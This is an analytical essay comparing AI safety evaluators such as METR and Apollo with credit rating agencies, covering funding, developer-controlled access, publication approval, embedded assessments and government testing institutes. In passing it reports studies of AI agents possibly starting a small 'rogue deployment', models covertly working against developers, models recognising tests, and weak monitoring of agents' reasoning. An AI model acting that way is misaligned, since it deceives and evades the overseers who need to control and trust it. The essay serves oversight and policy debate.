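A rating agency usually earned its fee on a mortgage deal only if the arranger used its rating. In a hypothetical case where an arranger has a 50% chance of using an honest rating and a 90% chance of using a generous one, honesty costs the agency an average of 40% of a fee per deal. If the client has to pay either way, the agency doesn't lose any of its fee on that deal by rating it honestly.

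But suppose the client also has three more jobs to offer, and the agency's chance of getting each one is again 50% after an honest verdict and 90% after a generous one. An honest verdict now costs the agency 1.2 fees in lost work on average, so it still has an incentive to be generous even if a flat fee means that no single payment depends on a result. Apollo's published rules don't limit how much of its income may come from one developer, and only a few developers make the most advanced models.

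Defenders of paid evaluation can reply that a developer has less reason than an arranger to punish an evaluator for bad news. An arranger needed the AAA grade to sell the security, but a developer can sell a model without a pass from Apollo. The developer may also want to hear about a flaw in a system it will keep running.

OpenAI gives an example from its release of gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download and retrain. To find out how dangerous someone could make the model, the company trained a version to be as harmful as possible and measured its capabilities. Few outsiders have the equipment to repeat this experiment, so OpenAI spent several weeks showing outside assessors its methods and results. It changed the training process in response to their recommendations, recorded which ones it had adopted, and gave reasons for rejecting the others. This is decent evidence that paid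 assessors can improve a developer's work, though the account is OpenAI's own, and a developer may find it harder to accept a recommendation not to release a model than one about its methods.

Some of Apollo's rules are also worryingly similar to the safeguards for rating analysts that satisfied the SEC in 2003. Recusing an employee who owns shares in a developer is sensible, but like those safeguards, it protects the individual's judgment without reducing the organisation's need for clients. The case for paid evaluators therefore depends mostly on the flat fee and the ban on side payments.

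### Evaluators that refuse developers' money

METR says that it has never accepted funding from AI companies. Its funding comes from foundations, individuals and pooled charitable funds, along with support from the UK AI Security Institute and a small contract with the European AI Office, which oversees the EU's rules for general AI models. It has accepted some donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies, but no longer does. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* adds that the organisation takes no compensation for its risk assessments.

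This goes further than Apollo's rules, because a disappointed developer has no current or future fee to withhold. METR also argues that independent funding lets it choose the research it thinks most useful. In 2025 it assessed several models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies' involvement. A rating agency that depended on issuers' fees had little reason to publish ratings that nobody had ordered.

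METR does, however, accept free use of developers' models, which it describes as significant in amount and uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. METR does not count this access as funding, but OpenAI lists subsidised model use among the forms of compensation it offers assessors, so by OpenAI's definition METR receives a kind of payment. The classification matters less than what would happen if a developer withdrew this access. METR could presumably pay for released models with its donors' money and do less work as a result, but it could not buy access to an unreleased model if the developer refused.

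Conflicts of interest can come from personal ties as well as funding. METR promises in its conflict-of-interest policy to reduce conflicts where it can and to disclose the rest in its assessments. The blogger SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, notes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges praises METR's candour but argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic under the standards of financial auditing, which would usually disqualify an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit.

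Gyges has a point about the standard. An evaluator who refuses money can still go easy on a friend, and an outside reader cannot tell how much to discount a finding for that. But the field is small, and the people who understand how frontier models work have often worked or socialised with the people who build them. Applying a strict accountants' rule today might leave very few qualified evaluators.

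Donors may have preferences too. METR describes its mission as helping the world avoid catastrophic mistakes with AI, and warns that humanity could lose control of advanced systems. Its donors presumably take that danger seriously, so if they influence its findings at all, they probably make them more alarming. Friends at AI companies might have the opposite effect. Nobody can measure the combined effect precisely, but a finding that some risk is low is more persuasive from an organisation whose supporters worry about that risk than from one that the developer paid.

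### Evaluation as a regulated profession

Apollo and METR wrote their own rules and can change them. Brundage and colleagues want rules that bind every evaluator, so that trust does not depend on the character of a few organisations. They propose a private industry of for-profit and non-profit auditors, but warn that developers' money poses a danger to it and call for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors.

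Their first safeguard is mandatory disclosure of financial relationships between auditor and developer. Disclosure helps readers who know how to use it, but credit ratings are not an encouraging precedent, since the issuer-pays model was publicly known before 2008.

They also want waiting periods when people move between auditing and the AI industry. Without one, an auditor who hopes to join a developer next year may use the audit to impress it, and an employee who leaves the developer may soon be auditing decisions made by former colleagues. Waiting periods partly answer Gyges, though they cover employment and not friendship.

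Their proposal for standard terms of engagement deals most directly with shopping. Developers now negotiate a separate contract with each evaluator, and the public rarely sees the terms. A developer could pick an evaluator that accepts a narrow scope or a long list of forbidden subjects. If every auditor had to work under the same terms, the developer would gain nothing by looking for weaker ones. It could still look for a more lenient auditor, because standard terms don't control which auditor is hired. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (2026) cites experts who worry about this because Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers.

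Brundage and colleagues would also let auditors set their own measures and criteria instead of confirming tests that the developer selected. Developers could correct factual errors but not press for a different conclusion. If the public version had to omit sensitive details, the company's board, and in some cases a regulator, would receive the full report. An audit's conclusions would lapse automatically once their assumptions no longer held. This rule would have made a large difference in 2006, when S&P and Moody's tightened their mortgage models but did not retest the securities they had already rated.

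Auditors also need oversight, so the paper proposes a non-profit body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Congress created that board in 2002, after the Enron accounting scandal, to inspect the auditors of listed companies. The government would approve the AI body's standards, and the body could revoke a bad auditor's accreditation. An auditor that skewed its findings to please one client would then risk its whole business, even if customers never noticed the error.

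Several of the paper's authors work for Apollo, METR and other organisations that do this kind of assessment, so they have an interest in its growth. The paper also recommends that governments require audits when they buy AI systems, particularly for uses such as health and defence. This would give developers a reason to submit to scrutiny. But governments would then rely on audits as regulators relied on credit ratings, which is a good argument for having the oversight body in place before the requirement.

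Anthropic has voluntarily adopted one part of this programme. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. It names three evaluators: METR, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture. A ban on equity removes one conflict of interest for all three, but a consultancy might also hope to sell the developer other services, and that hope can influence its verdict just as owning shares can.

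Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, raises a different objection and doubts that the field is ready for auditors. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that an audit needs a precise claim and an accepted method of checking it, and that neither exists for the risk of losing control of AI. Companies' claims are too vague to verify or disprove. When a company reports good scores on tests of a model's behaviour, it is hard to know whether training made the model safer or taught it to do well on the tests. Cotra would rather have outsiders investigate as scientists do, by forming hypotheses about the risk and finding new evidence for or against them.

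On this view, publishing the evidence is the best protection against an evaluator that is lenient toward the developer. Readers would still have to trust the evaluator not to lie, but they could assess its judgment for themselves. Signs of leniency would appear in the report, and a developer would find it harder to benefit from hiring a lenient evaluator. Cotra concedes that trade secrets and lack of time will always leave some evidence unpublished.

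The two approaches can coexist, but they offer different protection. An accredited auditor could give a reliable opinion based on documents the public never sees, much as rating agencies were meant to. Cotra's kind of investigator earns trust by reducing how much people need to rely on the investigator's opinion. While experts disagree about what counts as a safe model, Cotra's approach looks stronger, because accreditation can't certify that an auditor followed the accepted method until one exists.

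### METR's review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

The best evidence that an independent evaluator can publish unwelcome findings comes from METR's dealings with Anthropic. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models as of 15 July. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, and Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from it in high-stakes settings as low. In February it had rated the same risk as very low, as The Next Web noted in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

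Anthropic built its case from eight claims. It argued that the models were unlikely to be hiding strong abilities and very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affected their behaviour everywhere. It also argued that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm from misalignment that it knew about or that appeared only in particular circumstances. The company listed weaknesses in its argument, including the possibility that models recognised tests more often than it believed. It also included Claude's review of the assessment, but a review by the company's own model is a poor substitute for one by an independent reader.

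METR published its response on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, did no testing of their own for the review, and called it "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to redact any part of the review or veto it entirely, but did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but did not alter its conclusions.

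METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or its success in training the models to behave well. Anthropic and its competitors are working to make models more capable, so reassurance based on limited ability will not last long. Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1 by the time the review appeared.

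Jurkovic and colleagues criticized the report's argument more harshly than its conclusion. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. Their review resembles a rating agency confirming a bond's grade while warning that the issuer's method could not tell a good pool of loans from a bad one.

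METR also saw examples that Anthropic had removed from the public version of its report. They led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public could not examine these examples and had to rely on METR's description of their effect, but still learned that the removed evidence was unfavourable. Mortgage investors got no such information about the ratings that arrangers had turned down.

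METR made another criticism in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February report. The report claimed that there was very little catastrophic risk from models no more capable than Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim. METR (2026) published the review alongside an updated one, which took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make to the report.

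In November, after an assessment with much deeper access, METR reviewed the equivalent section of the August report. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR and Anthropic disagreed about where the models stood relative to a threshold Anthropic had set for itself, which is close to disputing a credit rating.

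The order of events also helps the case for independence. METR criticised Anthropic in May, and in October Anthropic announced that it was giving METR employee-like access to its systems. After similar criticism, an arranger of securities might have switched to a more obliging rating agency. But Anthropic had by then publicly promised stronger outside assessment and would have found it awkward to drop the best-known evaluator.

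### How much one critical review proves

In the October review, METR publicly criticised Anthropic while Anthropic held a veto. This refutes the strongest version of the sceptics' claim, that an evaluator who depends on a developer's cooperation can never criticise it in public. The criticism was also specific enough for outsiders to use, because METR separated the conclusion it accepted from the reasons it rejected.

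It is much weaker evidence that the evaluator's judgment was free of influence. Establishing that would require knowing what METR would have written if it had needed nothing from Anthropic, and no such review exists. Rating agencies also disappointed their clients at times, and they rated plenty of tranches BBB or lower even before the downgrades of 2007. They were accused of giving in to clients in close cases where a lot of business was at stake, and examples of them refusing to give in would not have answered that accusation.

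Anthropic also had fairly little to lose by accepting the criticism. METR agreed with the headline rating, and its review covered models as they had been three months earlier, so nothing in it blocked a launch. A harder test would be a review that rejected a developer's rating of "low" shortly before a valuable release. If that review were published on time and uncensored, it would be much stronger evidence of independence than several reviews that criticized the reasoning but accepted the result.

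A developer's veto also makes published reviews a selected sample. Anthropic did not block this review, but the public would not see one that a developer had blocked, so a single published example cannot show how often developers block them. Provisional credit ratings had the same selection problem.

The review provides the least evidence about evaluators who charge for their work. METR had no fee from Anthropic to lose, so its willingness to criticise cannot show that Apollo's flat fees and recusals protect Apollo equally well, let alone that they would protect a large consultancy with other services to sell. Paid evaluators would need their own record of unwelcome findings, preferably about clients who could easily go elsewhere.

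## The case that dependence on access brings the conflict back

An evaluator that takes no money from a developer still needs the developer's permission to see anything the public can't. Of the six model evaluations that METR lists from April 2025 to September 2026, five were partnerships with a developer. The sixth covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone can download. Developers may therefore be able to influence evaluators by granting or withholding access, much as issuers influenced rating agencies through fees.

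Access could give a developer even more influence over an evaluator than payment does. A rating agency that lost one bank's business could earn the same fee from another, but only OpenAI can let an outsider test an unreleased OpenAI model. The pressure also affects people who don't care about money. A conscientious evaluator who finds a minor but embarrassing weakness in how a developer monitors its models might keep quiet for the sake of safety, because publishing it might mean less access next year, when the models will be more capable and an outside check will matter more. Turning down the developer's money would not change that reasoning. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, pointed out in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that companies open their private models to testers voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side."

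Evaluators also need more access as they take on more important questions. Until recently, they mostly tested a finished model shortly before release. Apollo argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may come from a developer's own use of a model long before release. An evaluator studying these risks needs training records, monitoring logs and conversations with staff, all of which the developer controls.

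### Written approval before publication

In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside assessors. Under one of them, an assessor may publish its research only after submitting it to OpenAI "for review and approval in writing". OpenAI says it reviews publications to protect confidential information and check the facts. Those are sensible purposes, but the clause as published doesn't limit OpenAI to them, so it gives OpenAI much more power over what assessors publish than a narrower clause would.

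The excerpts also define confidential information broadly, including the assessor's own work product and the terms of the contract. An assessor would therefore also need OpenAI's permission to tell readers how much the contract restricted it. One excerpt ends most confidentiality obligations after two years, except for trade secrets, and exempts non-commercial research on model versions that OpenAI has made generally available. That exemption is useful to researchers, but it doesn't cover research on a model before OpenAI releases it.

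METR worked under a similar restriction when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR (2026) disclosed at the top of its post that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the text because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. Lawyers can check for trade secrets without help from communications staff, who normally protect a company's image. The disclosure at least made it clear to readers that they were seeing only what OpenAI had approved.

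An approval clause can change a report even if the developer never refuses anything. An author who expects a sentence to cause weeks of argument may leave it out. A record without refusals is therefore weak evidence that the clause is harmless.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report and silent exit

METR had obtained better terms a month earlier for a larger project, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought (the text in which a model reasons before it answers). They also provided non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally.

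METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without any human's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could start a small one but could not make it highly resistant to the companies' security and monitoring.

For the project, METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved which non-public facts it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. As a courtesy, METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication, and it made minor edits after hearing their comments. But the companies had no right to approve or veto the public report, and METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. METR also designed the exercise to follow a regular schedule instead of product launches, which should reduce the commercial cost of an unwelcome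 finding.

The companies could still redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR told readers about a redaction only if it thought the missing information was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. The companies removed several interesting supporting details that did not meet this test, and METR did not mark where they had been removed.

Until it approved the use of any of its non-public information in the report, each company could also leave without METR announcing its departure. METR had written the private reports before that point, so a company could probably learn what METR thought of it before deciding whether to stay. An arranger of mortgage securities had much the same choice when an agency gave it a provisional rating.

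A developer would have gained less from leaving METR's pilot than an arranger did from leaving a rating agency. The arranger could take its mortgage pool to another agency and publish a better grade. The developer would have avoided criticism but gained no favourable report to show customers. Readers would also have noticed if a company as prominent as OpenAI were missing, although they could not have told whether it had left or never joined.

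All four named companies stayed, so none left over an unfavourable finding. That counts in the pilot's favour, but the public cannot know whether a fifth company joined and left. The right to leave could also have affected the report even if no company used it, because METR had a reason to keep every participant reasonably content.

METR has acknowledged some of this influence. It says it relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that this affected the design of the pilot, including the offer of silent exit, as well as smaller judgments. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies' capabilities or safety.

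Omitting weak and irrelevant claims is good editing, and METR stands by its conclusions. The missing comparisons are a greater loss, since a customer choosing between Google and Anthropic would want to know which one monitors its agents more carefully. Credit ratings, despite their faults, existed to make such comparisons. METR's admissions therefore show that its need for access influenced what it published, at least in detail and emphasis, but not that it softened its central finding, which was unfavorable to all four companies.

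### Scarce time and staff

A developer can also limit an evaluation without censoring it, by giving the evaluator too little time. Some testers told Axios in the summer of 2026 that they had far less time before a release than they used to, sometimes days instead of weeks. Researchers often share one connection to the model with other testers and soon reach its usage cap. An outsider with a few days and a capped connection could easily miss an ability like Astra's browser attack, which took 29 hours to succeed.

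Money helps with this problem but does not solve it completely. CNBC (2026) reported that METR had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, but still had fewer than 50 full-time staff. METR publishes far fewer judgments than the Moody's mortgage group did with about 25 analysts, but each one may require examining a huge quantity of computer logs.

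The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in was an extreme case. OpenAI let two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, work at its offices for two days, and later invited them back twice, for six days in total. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly worse than human researchers in judgment and reliability, according to Mother Jones. The team still published a detailed report, which Tomek Korbak, a former OpenAI researcher, said revealed the scale of the incident. The access was evidently useful, but OpenAI decided when it began and ended.

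Because evaluators are scarce, they also have some power: a developer that wants credible scrutiny has few alternatives. But Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that to be independent, an auditor must be able to publish an unfavourable report without worrying about losing future work, as well as go unpaid.

### The promise of employee-like access

On 12 September 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge the same day and promised evaluators "employee-like access". Both pledges were for embedded assessments, in which outsiders work inside a developer for weeks or months. An embedded evaluator who finds a strange log entry can ask an engineer to explain it, while someone testing a finished model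 from outside may never learn that the log exists.

More than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter on 18 September asking that these evaluators be "meaningfully independent". They wanted to exclude organisations that AI companies own or govern, that have other significant business with those companies, or whose pay depends on their findings. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reported the letter and said that Anthropic would directly fund the work of Accenture, its first choice of evaluator. The letter's minimum conditions, as reported, covered ownership and money but not who would control access.

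That became the main subject of negotiation. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. The fear is reasonable, since an evaluator that works with several competing developers will learn things about each that the others would want to know, and its staff may later work for a rival. But information about how a company trains its models can also be evidence about whether the models are safe, so a redaction that protects a trade secret may also remove the evidence that supports a finding.

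METR published its own proposals on 14 October. It asked for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. The next day, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They could not see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's findings on the company's risks, incidents and practices. It could still require narrowly defined redactions, but METR could question them publicly without revealing the redacted material.

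These terms are much better than written approval, and they show that an evaluator can depend on a developer's consent for access without giving the developer control of the conclusions. But Anthropic also says that evaluators should not depend on the company financially or operationally. A team that works at Anthropic's offices, on Anthropic's computers and with Anthropic's permission depends on it operationally, even if the team is free to publish.

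Anthropic does not offer these terms to everyone. It is developing three tiers of access:

- An evaluator in the lowest tier studies a narrow question and needs approval to publish.
- In the middle tier, it gets more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions it can publicly challenge.
- The highest tier adds employee-like access, with similar publication rights.

METR is in the highest tier and SecureBio is in the lowest. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and greater publication rights afterwards. SecureBio therefore has to judge Anthropic's work while Anthropic decides whether to move it up a tier, which is close to the position of a rating agency hoping for the next deal. Extending trust gradually makes sense when an organisation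 will handle dangerous information, but Anthropic could reduce the problem by publishing in advance what SecureBio must do to move up, and by basing the decision on how well SecureBio protects secrets rather than on what it concludes.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

While OpenAI was negotiating with its own evaluators, it dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for the outside team that investigated the Hugging Face incident.

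OpenAI says an internal investigation found that the three researchers had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement of 9 October, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), the company said it had uncovered a significant breach of trust beyond what the three described in their public letter. It denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns or speaking out, and said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It also said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and remained committed to embedding them. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, had earlier cited people familiar with the matter as saying that the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

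The researchers give a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had named only one reason, the way Korbak communicated with METR, and had given no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," Korbak added, in a post reproduced by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Korbak believed the real reason was months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had complained of too much contact with outside safety organisations. Balesni denied leaking the company's intellectual property, and the three researchers' letter said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

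The public evidence does not show which account is right. OpenAI has not said what the information was, and the researchers may not know everything its investigation found. The dismissals could still damage outside evaluation even if OpenAI's account is accurate. An evaluator with access to thousands of files needs employees to point out which ones matter, and those employees will be less helpful if they think one careless message could get them fired. CNBC reported that Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders.

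Mortgage bankers sometimes tried to have a difficult analyst removed from a deal. An AI developer doesn't need to have an evaluator removed if it can remove its own employees who talk most openly to that evaluator. The two sides dispute whether OpenAI did this. A written rule about what employees may share, available to both METR and its contacts, would make such disputes easier to judge.

### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

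On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements for a first phase of embedded assessments. METR will examine reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its responses.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
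| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | METR sets its own priorities, but only within that run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks on site, with no public results about models that are only for internal use |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some |

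Despite their different policies on payment, METR and Apollo both have to stay within a scope that OpenAI accepted. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's scope was narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. METR and OpenAI have provisionally agreed on a wider assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, without settling its scope. Transluce and OpenAI also plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with broader access. Both plans give OpenAI a chance to show that the first phase was only a beginning, but they also leave METR and Transluce negotiating for future access while they assess the company.

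Apollo announced the most detailed terms. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. It may also request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because it dislikes the finding. Apollo may tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions.

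The rule on conversations with employees is stricter. If, for example, an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor failed for a week during training, Apollo can't publish this on the engineer's word. It must establish the failure independently, perhaps from logs, or ask OpenAI to confirm it in a formal statement, which the agreement calls an attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo's terms, quoted by Mowshowitz, allow Apollo to report this and explain how it limits the conclusions.

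Attestation protects OpenAI from rumours and honest misunderstandings, but it also lets the company refuse to confirm something true. The right to report a refusal partly offsets this. Apollo calls such rights to explain the limits of its work "meta-transparency", and *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes them as essential to the project. Unlike silent exit, they let readers know that something is missing, even if readers can't learn what it is.

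OpenAI's terms for evaluators during the summer had been clearly worse than Apollo's. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's internal monitoring from 21 July to 11 August. OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

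Critics found the new agreements much weaker than what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected to the narrow scopes and said that only two of the four assessors seemed really free to talk to employees. Apollo may discuss confidential matters only with staff whom OpenAI has approved. If another employee approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx also said that none of the assessors could read Slack, the messaging service where employees discuss their work. Real employees face neither restriction, so "employee-like" describes the access poorly. Von Arx's objections appeared in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

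The dismissed researchers made the same complaint based on their experience inside the company. Balesni recalled asking colleagues why outside auditors had to negotiate over small improvements in access when Altman had already made a public commitment. Korbak called the September pledge an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI was quietly walking back. Mowshowitz welcomed the investigations but noted that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

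OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also told NPR, the American public radio network, that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said that the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. This is a fair defence of a pilot, and few companies of any kind give outsiders so much access. But it defends Altman's promise less well, because he described the access an evaluator would have, and employees' access does not depend on an industry standard.

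The evaluators acknowledged that the promise had not been kept. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out the project's scope and working conditions before the work began, and Transluce said its access was not comparable to an employee's. Apollo had written in September that meaningful outside testing required employee-equivalent access, but in November it accepted less. It honestly described the project as a pilot towards embedded evaluation, but it had little choice about accepting less access if it wanted to see the training data at all.

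The disagreement became public again in early December. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the access OpenAI initially planned to give. He said Apollo would have access to the company's largest training run so far, transcripts, monitors and staff, and could ask for more. He was also disappointed by what looked like an attempt to influence decisions while talks were still open. Neither side has publicly identified a request that OpenAI refused, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), so outsiders can't tell exactly where OpenAI limits Apollo's access.

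Meinke's complaint supports both sides of the argument about access. OpenAI could apparently narrow an assessment after announcing it, and no rule about fees would prevent that. But Apollo, which usually charges its clients, publicly criticised this client while still needing its cooperation. A rating agency that valued an arranger's business would be very unlikely to do that in the middle of a deal. Meinke was objecting to the terms, though, and we don't yet know whether Apollo will be as blunt about OpenAI's models.

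Nightingale predicted in a memo that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. Such a report would be more useful than a confident finding based on a small selection of records, if readers understood that it gave no assurance. But OpenAI could still truthfully say that outside experts had spent four months inside the company.

### Whether evaluation mainly serves the companies

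Gabriel Alfour, who advises the campaign group ControlAI, thinks this kind of publicity is much of what developers gain from evaluation. Alfour argues that evaluation organisations do more harm than good, for three reasons.

Alfour argues that tests matter only if the law stops companies from building or releasing dangerous models. Alfour says no such law exists, and knows of no model that a developer has blocked, delayed or restricted because of an outside evaluation. Alfour would also make companies prove that their research is safe, since leading experts have warned that AI could cause human extinction. Evaluators instead let companies continue until somebody shows that a particular model is dangerous.

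Alfour's third reason is that evaluators are not independent, because developers decide whether and when they get access and what they must keep confidential. Insiders told Alfour that they could not oppose AI companies publicly without losing access to the models. Evaluators list those companies as partners, and people take the evaluators' silence about extinction as a sign that nothing is urgent.

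Some critics replied that AI laws already exist, such as the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, and that evaluators' work helped get such laws passed. That answers part of the complaint, but Alfour was asking for laws that require companies to act on a worrying result. A better reply is that lawmakers find it hard to demand a test nobody knows how to perform. If competent evaluators already exist, a new law only has to make their work compulsory. Supporters of this view compare AI with medicines. The United States did not require proof that new drugs worked until 1962, after earlier laws had built up a regulator and a scandal had angered the public.

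Critics of the argument about independence respond that few people understand advanced AI, so some movement between developers and evaluators is inevitable. They would rather judge evaluators by their decisions than by their acquaintances. Alfour answered that people can hide their reasons for a decision more easily than their personal and professional ties, which are still evidence, though weaker. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has similarly questioned METR's independence because of alleged ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR says that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. The social ties it has disclosed support a concern about friendships but not about investors' money.

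METR's decisions partly support Alfour. Its review of Anthropic's August risk report showed that evaluators can criticise developers publicly, but METR has also admitted that it accepted redactions and left out some unflattering claims, partly to preserve the relationships its access depends on. These concessions fall well short of showing that evaluation is harmful. The public knows about the companies' monitoring weaknesses and the limits on the assessments largely because evaluators accepted imperfect terms and then described them.

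Alfour's objection about the burden of proof is harder to answer because better contracts would not resolve it. Even an embedded team with complete access would be looking for problems in a model that the company was already free to build. Changing that would take legislation, which, unlike a contract, could also give evaluators the right to examine a model without its developer's consent.

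## Government testing institutes: independence, access and political interest

Existing government testers are the obvious candidates for any legal right to examine AI models. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, test models before release, and the European Union's AI Office has legal powers to evaluate them. Taxpayers fund all three, so an unhappy developer cannot withhold a fee. But the British and American institutes still need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model, and their governments have their own interests in what the tests find.

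### The case for public testers

The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) sets out the official case for government testing. Outside evaluators can check a company's claims without a conflict of interest and choose which risks to test. A state body can also use what the government knows about national security threats.

The clearest advantage of a government institute is that it loses no client when it finds a model dangerous. A rating agency can lose its next job by giving a harsh verdict, and so can an evaluator on a flat fee. The institute's budget depends instead on politicians, some of whom are more generous than others. The American centre gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to the Associated Press report in WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*.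 METR raised about seven times the American centre's annual budget in commitments over six months.

Some tests also need a government for practical reasons. To judge whether a model could help somebody engineer a pathogen, a tester may want classified data on existing engineered pathogens. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues point out that private firms have difficulty working with classified material at scale, and in some fields cannot access the most sensitive material. They also warn against exaggerating this need. A tester can find out whether a model gives good advice on a failed laboratory procedure without any security clearance.

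Thurnherr and colleagues propose nine criteria for deciding who should design a test, including its cost, its urgency and the expertise it requires. The criterion closest to the problem of credit ratings concerns incentives. The worse the possible harm, the more it matters that the designer wants to prevent it. If the developer and the private evaluators both have other incentives, they would give public bodies a larger role. However, they note that public testing uses a lot of resources and does little to help other evaluators develop. They would let the quickest capable organisation handle an urgent test, even if it is a company.

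Other industries have made similar choices. Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine auditing regimes. As Thurnherr and colleagues summarise the findings, public bodies do more of the testing and judging where risks are high and information is sensitive, and sometimes they appoint private auditors to do it for them. Too much public involvement can make a regime less efficient. (Stein is also one of Thurnherr's co-authors, so the two papers don't count as separate opinions.)

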